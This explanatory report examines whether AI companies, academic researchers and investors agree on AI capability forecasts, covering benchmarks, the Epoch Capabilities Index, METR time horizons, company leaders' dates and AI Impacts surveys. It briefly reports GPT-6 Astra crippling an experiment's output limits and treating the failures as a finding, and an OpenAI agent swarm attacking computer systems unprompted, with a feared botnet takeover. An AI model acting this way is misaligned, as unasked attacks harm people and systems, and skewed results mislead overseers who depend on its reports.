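# Do AI companies, academic researchers and investors agree on where AI capabilities are heading?

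## What is being forecast, and what agreement and reliability mean

A forecast of AI capabilities is a prediction of what AI systems will be able to do by some date. Frontier companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable AI models, rely on these forecasts to decide how large a model to train next and what safeguards to prepare for it. Academic AI researchers rely on them when choosing problems and advising governments, and investors do so when pricing shares in AI companies or lending money for data centres.

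These groups could all agree and still be wrong, so agreement and reliability are separate questions. The answers to both depend on what is being forecast. People use "AI progress" to mean at least four things: scores on benchmarks, the ability to do real work, the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and effects on the economy.

### From benchmark scores to economic effects

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of marking the answers. A forecast that some model will score 90% on a named benchmark by next December is attractive mainly because it is easy to settle, but one can conclude much less from it than one might think. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives several reasons. Designers often set a benchmark's difficulty by the abilities of earlier models rather than those of people, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers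 sometimes train a model to the test.

Hong and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested models on work that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of that work had an employee handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped the length of the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then treated the failures as a finding about those models. Two people who forecast the same benchmark scores for next year can therefore still disagree about which jobs AI will be able to do.

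Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but each survey sets its own definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by a careers non-profit, notes that company leaders often leave the term unclear. The forecasting site Metaculus uses a four-part definition that includes robotics, so a system could do most remote jobs and still not meet it. A system could also meet it without being able to do most remote jobs or come up with new scientific ideas. The AI Impacts surveys of published researchers ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) instead of AGI, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. They ask separately about full automation of labour, meaning machines that could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than humans.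 Respondents expect full automation decades later than HLMI, even though an occupation seems to be made up of tasks.

People disagree about whether to apply the label "AGI" even to models they can use today. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had said AGI was here. Two months later, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick called Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI", meaning that it is far better at some things than at others. Brockman and Mollick could agree on all the models' test scores and still use the label differently.

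An investor can fully accept a company's forecast of AGI and still doubt its forecast of revenue, because economic effects don't follow directly from capability. Work that meets 65% of a standard still needs a person to check and repair it, and Hong and colleagues suggest that this is why the economic impact lags. Once a model does a task well enough, people hand over the whole task. Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making, which it dropped from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. If this is right, capability could improve steadily for years with modest economic results and then produce large ones quickly. Price also matters, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already cannot justify the cost of Fable 5.2. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from first availability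 to wide use, also takes time that no benchmark measures.

### How researchers measure capability

A benchmark hardly distinguishes one model from another when scores are near 0% or 100%. According to Latent Space, GPT-6 Astra has reached 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 99.9% on the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3. Comparisons over several years therefore need a measure that still distinguishes models after they approach the top score on any one test.

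The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one score. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, the index borrows item response theory from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who sat different exams. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the underlying method, which places models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each AI model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

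1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 160 scores 50%, one at 174 scores 80%, and one at 188 scores 94%. The two steps are equal on the index, but the second adds less than half as much to the score, and someone watching only the benchmark would think that progress had slowed.

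Epoch AI set the ECI's scale arbitrarily, fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It refits the statistical model as results come in, so an older AI model's score can change without new tests of it. Epoch also warns that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, which inflates the index. The essay *General capability* raises a more basic objection by comparing the ECI to IQ. The size of each interval depends on statistical assumptions, and the underlying trait is a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which may be a distorted measure of general ability. A straight line on the ECI is therefore weak evidence that ability is growing at a constant rate.

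METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability in more familiar units. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of the chance of success against human time, and finds the time at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

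A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; models usually finish them much faster. A model's chance of success also varies widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so a "two-hour task" is closer to two hours of work for a new hire than for an experienced colleague.

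The trend in time horizons is more robust than any single value. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, while a plausible systematic error could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The data on human times are weakest for long tasks. As of January 2026, METR (2026) had measured these times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, adds that equal multiples of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

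### Where the frontier stands in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2 set the current ECI record of 174 in November, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026. Six days later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. The *Brief* put the previous record-holder, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had earlier given that model 166 and Fable 5.1 164. Epoch's refitting probably explains the difference between the two scores for GPT-6 Astra. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The latest gain of five points in two months is well ahead of that trend, though it is only one release.

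METR's time horizon offers a rough cross-check. When Epoch launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. At that ratio, 14 points a year would mean nearly three doublings a year, or one about every four months. METR's latest figures are close to this. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

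Those figures come from METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's older tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours, and the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

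Epoch found the same gap when it tested models on its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six recent models on real Epoch tasks and found that none met the standard for employees, not even the two at the top of the ECI. A leading score on the index therefore doesn't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, supports this point with the companies' own data. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derived from ECI scores were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for research inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios depend on how Naam converted ECI scores to horizons, but a large gap would remain even if that conversion were considerably off.

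### Who the three groups are

The frontier companies' forecasts come from their chief executives, published plans and staff. Academic AI researchers are harder to separate, because the large surveys draw on people who publish AI papers, many of whom work in industry. Investors include venture funds, shareholders and lenders, who do not all need the same forecast to come true. A lender wants only repayment and gains nothing if AI exceeds expectations, while a venture fund may need extraordinary results from a few of its companies.

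Some organisations are both AI companies and investors. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, build and finance most AI data centres. Google is a hyperscaler, owns a frontier developer and has invested in Anthropic, a competitor. Microsoft and Amazon hold stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively and also develop their own models. Through their capital expenditure (capex), meaning spending on long-lived assets, here mainly data centres and chips, these companies invest in products that they also build or sell. Academics consult for AI companies, and some have worked in both groups. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google in the decade to 2023. Agreement between groups is weaker evidence when their members overlap, because the same opinion may be counted twice.

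The groups also have different evidence. Companies test models for months before anyone outside can use them, and outsiders learn what the companies choose to disclose. In November 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic, and Naam complains that Anthropic had METR redact the most compelling evidence. A company forecast that looks rash to academics may be based on a model they have not tried, or it may be influenced by the company's need to raise money. 80,000 Hours says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems, but lists selection bias and incentives to hype among their weaknesses. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a forecast reflects better information or these weaknesses. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records in past forecasting tournaments, offer a comparison from outside all three groups, but they usually know less about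 AI.

### Agreement, accuracy and calibration

Forecasts are *shared* when they differ little both within each group and between groups. Both conditions matter because two groups can have the same average forecast even when forecasts within each group differ by half a century. Forecasts are *reliable* when they are accurate, meaning close to what happened, and calibrated, meaning that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance will occur.

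Suppose that two groups of five people forecast the year of some event, and that it happens in 2036.

| | Forecasts | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2029, 2030, 2030, 2030, 2031 | 2030 | 6 years |
| Group B | 2026, 2031, 2036, 2041, 2046 | 2036 | none |

Members of both groups miss by six years on average. Group A's members agree with each other and are wrong. Group B's forecasts span 20 years, but their average is exactly right because the errors point in opposite directions and cancel. In general, the squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. People who read the same charts and face the same incentives tend to err in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts removes little of the error.

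Calibration alone is not enough either. Suppose two forecasters answer the same 20 yes-or-no questions, ten of which turn out "yes". The first answers 50% every time. The second answers 90% to ten questions, nine of which turn out "yes", and 10% to the other ten, one of which turns out "yes". Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones. The Brier score reflects this difference. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. The first forecaster scores 0.25 and the second scores 0.09.

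Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many questions with known outcomes, but AGI, on any one definition, will arrive at most once. Evaluators therefore have to judge long-range forecasters on shorter-range questions, and 80,000 Hours cautions that skill at those may not carry over to radically new events decades away.

### Medians and 10%, 50% and 90% dates

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, and surveys usually collect a few points from that spread. The 10% date is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 10% chance of having happened. The 50% date is the year by which it is as likely as not to have happened. The 90% date leaves a 10% chance that it happens later or never.

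The 50% date is the median of one person's forecast. A survey's "median forecast" is usually the median of all respondents' 50% dates, which doesn't show how far respondents differed or how unsure each of them was. For example, two people might both give 2035 as their 50% date, but one has a 10% date of 2031 and a 90% date of 2042; the other has 2027 and 2090. Anyone who wants to be ready before the risk reaches 10% has four years less on the second forecast. If the event hasn't happened by 2035, that doesn't prove either person wrong, because both gave that outcome a 50% chance.

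Percentiles work the same way for quantities. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisits a forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have measured by the end of 2026. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Cotra therefore saw a 60% chance that the answer would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. By early March METR's estimate for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already about 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval on METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains Cotra's whole 15-to-40-hour range.

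## What the leading AI companies expect

Few company leaders give 10%, 50% and 90% dates. Most offer an argument with a single date attached, or a phrase such as "a few years". Anthropic and OpenAI make much the same argument:

1. Models keep improving as developers train them with more computing power.
2. Models become good enough to do most of the research that improves models.
3. That research makes progress faster.
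4. Systems beyond human level therefore arrive within a few years.

The evidence gets thinner further down the list.

### Scaling and reinforcement learning

A scaling law describes how a model's errors fall as its developers use more computing power to train it. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the 2020 paper that made these laws well known. In it, each tenfold increase in computing power cut a language model's error in predicting text by about 11%, and this pattern held over many such increases.

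In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that the scaling laws now have over a decade of evidence behind them. If they hold for "only a year or two longer", he expects AI that amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The evidence is strong for prediction error. Amodei also treats the laws as predicting general cognitive ability, but nobody has a formula that turns an 11% drop in error into the ability to do a particular job.

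Reinforcement learning gives developers another way to use computing power. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with companies' growing use of reinforcement learning. The timing doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, but that explanation fits what METR and Epoch saw in November 2026, when models did better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can do the grading.

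Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, also from June 2026, extends the trend in time horizons to tasks of several days in 2026 and of weeks in 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 could do 12-hour tasks early in 2026, and horizons were doubling about every four months. That pace implies more precise figures than Anthropic's. Two more doublings would give 48 hours by late 2026, close to the work week that METR's November update implied for GPT-6 Astra, and three more would give nearly ten work weeks by late 2027.

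### Models that do AI research

The companies use the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI models designing and training their own successors without people. Anthropic says that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. It bases its case for expecting it on the difference between carrying out research, which Claude now does well, and choosing what to research, which Claude does much less well.

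Claude's results in carrying out research are impressive. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. It scored results by how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and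 the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment, using 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. It showed Claude only what had come before and asked what to do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's choice better than the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Since Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgment than its researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, though the grader was also a Claude model.

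Anthropic has two replies to the objection that choosing problems is the part of research that matters, and that a model without "research taste" remains an assistant. It says models may learn taste after failing at it for a while, as they did with explaining jokes. It also argues that most progress doesn't need much taste, because ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, come years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

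The second reply is somewhat persuasive even if Claude never develops taste. Suppose that choosing directions takes 5% of a researcher's time and Claude does everything else. Each researcher could then direct 20 times as many projects. But those projects would need far more computing power for experiments, which Claude doesn't create by writing code faster. OpenAI says that in its own work, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of researchers' effort, and that computing power also limits progress.

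Even people who agree about the models' usefulness are therefore uncertain how much faster research would go. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) recommended a bigger sample and a different framing for the company's staff surveys.

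Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, also disagree about how much higher output speeds up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. In its response, *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would be enough. If Redwood is right, a true fourfold gain would already have brought Anthropic most of the way to a doubling.

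### The companies' internal figures

Both companies now publish numbers on how much of their research AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. This figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

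A model may overrate the work of similar models, so the 26% may be too high. The rise since February is harder to dismiss, because a constant bias would have inflated the February figure too. Neither figure measures speed. If people would otherwise have done that 26% themselves, and it now takes them no time, they could finish the same work about 1.35 times as fast. Time spent on supervision reduces that gain, and Claude's help with the other 74% increases it. The share also doesn't distinguish important results from routine maintenance. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor such figures.

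OpenAI instead estimates the share of tasks its agents complete without human help. Its *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, put that share at an estimated 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, so errors in them could put tasks in the wrong band.

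The averages cover very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI says a failure at any stage can hold up the whole research process. It uses Epoch's division of AI research into six phases, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. If failures were independent, an agent with a 79% chance of success at each phase would get through all six without a failure only 24% of the time. In practice, people and agents catch some errors and try again, which is much of what researchers now do.

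OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), explains how the company measured success between January and July. An AI classifier judged outcomes from the records of agents' sessions, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably removes much exploratory research, where it is often unclear for weeks whether an idea has worked. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the latest six months needed at least one human intervention.

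The researchers also choose which tasks to delegate to agents. If they learn what agents do well and delegate more of it, the success rate rises even if the models haven't improved. If they grow more confident and delegate harder work, the success rate understates how much the models have improved. OpenAI reports that delegated tasks have become more complex, which suggests the second effect is larger. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning, though.

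These in-house results show the same gap that Naam found between benchmark-based time horizons and the companies' own data. Real tasks depend more on unwritten context and on code that other people keep changing than the tasks in METR's suite do.

Heavy use of AI agents doesn't prove progress either. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday, but Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. The median researcher's use cost over $600 a day at list prices in August and $2,400 in October. The heaviest users reach $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), but OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development". The spending does show that OpenAI values the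 agents enough to give them a great deal of computing power that it could use or sell elsewhere.

### The leaders' dates

The dates below refer to different events, and some of the leaders have given more than one.

| Leader | What they expect | By when | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | One generation of AI builds the next autonomously | Possibly 2027 or early 2028 | January 2026 |
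| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Powerful AI" | Likely by about mid-2028, if scaling laws hold | June 2026 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Early versions of superintelligence | Possibly about 2028 | February 2026 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a goal) | Repeated September 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 50% chance by 2030 | January 2026 |
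| Elon Musk, xAI | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026 or 2027 | January 2026 |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Superintelligence | "In sight", no date | July 2025 |

Amodei's forecasts became more urgent during 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI might be able to develop new AI autonomously in one to two years. In a February interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he gave about a 90% chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years, and his hunch was that the odds of it arriving within one to three years were roughly 50/50. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had become "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems in July without being asked to, and Amodei feared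 that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a forecast of what AI could do by September 2027, so the absence of such an attack would not show whether it was right. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was overtaking people "in domain after domain".

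OpenAI's date is a target, which a company may set without expecting to meet it. In October 2025 Altman announced the goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI says it met the first goal on time. It defines an intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged this by its own measurements, and its definition includes no required success rate. The 2028 researcher would also work under human supervision, so OpenAI could meet that goal without AI that improves itself unaided.

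At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Altman went further than the company's research goals. He said early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centres might contain more of the world's intellectual capacity than people do.

Hassabis is more cautious. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because a system can check its own answers. He added that the natural sciences may need physical experiments, and that coming up with a good question or theory is harder still. His estimate of a 50% chance by 2030 therefore refers to a demanding standard that includes scientific creativity. It is consistent with his 2025 statement that an automated AI researcher was a few years away.

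At the same forum, Musk said he expected AI smarter than any individual human by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest, and smarter than all of humanity together by about 2030 or 2031. This is harder to reconcile with Hassabis's forecast, because on any ordinary reading, an AI smarter than every individual would have the abilities that Hassabis thinks AI is as likely as not to lack at the end of the decade.

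Zuckerberg has said more about Meta's strategy than about when he expects superintelligence. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being unprepared if superintelligence came early would be worse. A company that reasons this way will build for an early date even if it thinks a later one is more likely, so its spending is a poor guide to its median forecast.

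The companies also differ on speed. Amodei describes a sharp acceleration, but OpenAI says overall progress will probably be slower than the gains on its measures of coding and agent use. Neither company expects every gain in capability to change daily life immediately. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that when computers became able to converse like people, a milestone set several decades earlier, "not much about the world changed".

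Nearly all these forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, but Amodei and others now want a slowdown. If powerful AI has not arrived by mid-2028, it may be hard to tell whether the forecasts were wrong or a slowdown succeeded.

### Conflicts of interest

Bold forecasts help companies raise money and recruit staff, and frightening ones may help too. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, a newsletter post about the January essay, Ojha describes a familiar complaint that Amodei is protecting Anthropic's market position or using public fear to slow competitors. Ojha doesn't believe it, and sees Amodei as someone close to the frontier who feels obliged to describe what is coming.

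One defence of the leaders' forecasts is that they have early access to models. Some of the private evidence must be important, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. But early access helps less with longer-range forecasts. Someone who has used a model due for release next spring knows more than the public about 2027, but has to extrapolate to 2030 like everyone else.

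A second defence is that the same leaders warn about their own products. In his January essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei names AI companies as "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026). These warnings are good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that the leaders are just advertising. They are weaker evidence that the leaders' capability forecasts are right, because a warning that a product is dangerous also implies that it is powerful.

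A company's sacrifices should count for more than its warnings. After the July incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on Astra because of the model's possible cyber capabilities, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Most of the sacrifice was temporary or avoidable, though, since work on other models took up about 85% of the computing power freed from Astra. Publishing a 25% success rate for an important kind of coding is also a small sacrifice, and a company interested only in hype would probably have left the figure out.

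AI companies' forecasts could all be too early even if nobody is exaggerating. People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to join or found an AI company, and they then work among others who made the same choice.

### Dissent within the industry

Some prominent people in the industry reject the first step of the argument, at least for current methods. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, left the company to found a start-up that builds "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world behaves. He argues that language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become. The Decoder reported in 2026 that a growing number of researchers regard the large companies' approach as a dead end and want new architectures. These critics may have their own conflicts of interest, because a start-up with a different architecture needs investors to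 believe that the existing one will fail.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, takes a position in between. In a November 2025 interview, he said that scaling alone would no longer be enough and that models generalise much worse than people. But he still expected AI that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years. The early end of that range is close to Hassabis's even-odds date. The interview is a year old, and the ECI has since risen faster than its earlier trend implied.

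People who accept the whole argument also disagree about pace. Around the release of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, Pachocki called recent progress surprisingly slow and promised big leaps. He was asking for the slowdown by September.

Anthropic says the sceptics could be right if its exponential curves turn out to be S-curves that are about to flatten, because the judgment of a great researcher may not come from more data and computing power. Chips or electricity might also run short. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far followed the same curve. Sutskever's doubts start from the same measurements. He thinks the tests are missing something, because models do very well on them but much less well at ordinary work.

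## What academic AI researchers expect

Most academic AI researchers probably agree with Sutskever that scaling alone will not produce human-level AI. They agree much less on when such AI will arrive. The largest surveys of their forecasts also include industry authors and date from 2024 or earlier.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The 2023 round ran from 5 to 24 October and drew 2,778 responses from people who had published in the previous year at one of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal.

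According to its *FAQ* on methods, AI Impacts wrote to every author from these venues whose contact details it could find. That was about 20,000 people, of whom 15% took part. It paid respondents and sent many reminders. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so that people with strong views about risk would have no special reason to accept or refuse.

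A 15% response rate still leaves room for bias. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI were less likely to open the survey. If those researchers also expect slower progress, the survey's dates are too early. But people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were only 84% as likely as the average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner than others, which would make the survey's dates too late. AI Impacts could measure this second bias because it could look up non-respondents' demographic details, but it had no way of knowing their opinions.

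Respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, the corresponding dates were 2037 and 2116. The 50% dates have changed as follows:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Both dates moved about a third of the way towards the present between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out in that time. The 2023 survey also included researchers from four more publication venues, but they answered much as the others did, so the wider sample doesn't explain the change.

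Researchers' forecasts for specific tasks changed much less than their forecasts for when AI would be able to do everything. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in both years, such as folding laundry and writing a good high-school history essay. On average, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do a task moved one year earlier, though for 11 tasks it moved later.

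### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

Respondents put full automation of labour 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), although it should come no later, since jobs are made up of tasks. AI Impacts' wording makes full automation even easier to reach, because it requires only that machines *could be built* for each occupation. In both questions, AI Impacts asked respondents to consider feasibility and ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

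AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, with 1,714 people answering about HLMI and 774 about full automation, so the gap doesn't come from asking different kinds of people. It doesn't come from the statistics either. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the answers that people typed in. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the event reached a stated probability, and the other half gave the probability for a stated number of years. These are the median answers:

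| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |

The table shows a second effect of wording. The median respondent asked for years expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, by 2043, but the median respondent asked for probabilities gave only a 30% chance by then. The forecast for full automation by the same year was 2%, although AI Impacts was asking about nearly the same event.

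Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the tasks and occupations questions gave such different answers. One difference they point out is that only the tasks question (HLMI) told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably explains little of the gap, because it could explain much only if respondents thought a disruption lasting decades was quite likely.

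The other difference, which looks more important, is that before answering about full automation, people gave dates for four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher). They then had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and say when machines could do it. Someone who has just decided that machines won't match surgeons until 2090 can hardly say that they will match everyone by 2050. The question about "every task" comes with no such reminder, so people answering it may be thinking mainly of desk work.

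If that is right, the later date might be the better one, because people had thought about the hard cases first. But thinking of a real surgeon may also remind people of licences, lawsuits and patients' preferences, even though they were told to ignore adoption. The surveys don't show which explanation is right. AI Impacts could test them by asking some people about the hardest *tasks* before the HLMI question.

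Respondents also disagree sharply about full automation. Adamczewski found that their probabilities of it happening by 2080 and by 2100 formed two big clusters, one near zero and the other near 100%, so an average that falls between the clusters describes few respondents.

Adamczewski suggests combining the two questions into one forecast, which gives a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. This would discourage people from quoting whichever result they prefer, and Adamczewski found that the HLMI date had been reported far more widely than the other. However, averaging the two answers doesn't resolve the inconsistency between them, and 2073 may not be the date anyone actually believes. Adamczewski's advice to show the range of answers is more useful. A quarter of experts put the probability of full automation by 2048 below 1%, and another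 quarter put it above 60%.

The forecasts are therefore too unstable to support a claim like "researchers expect human-level AI in 2047". They better support weaker claims, such as that the expected dates have moved earlier, which doesn't depend on how the question was worded. Even the respondents who gave probabilities, whose answers implied later dates, put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

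### What the AAAI survey asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of AI research in March 2025. The panel surveyed 475 people, 67% of them academics. It asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Assuming that everyone answered the question, at least about 64% of the academics must have chosen one of those two answers, even if every non-academic did too.

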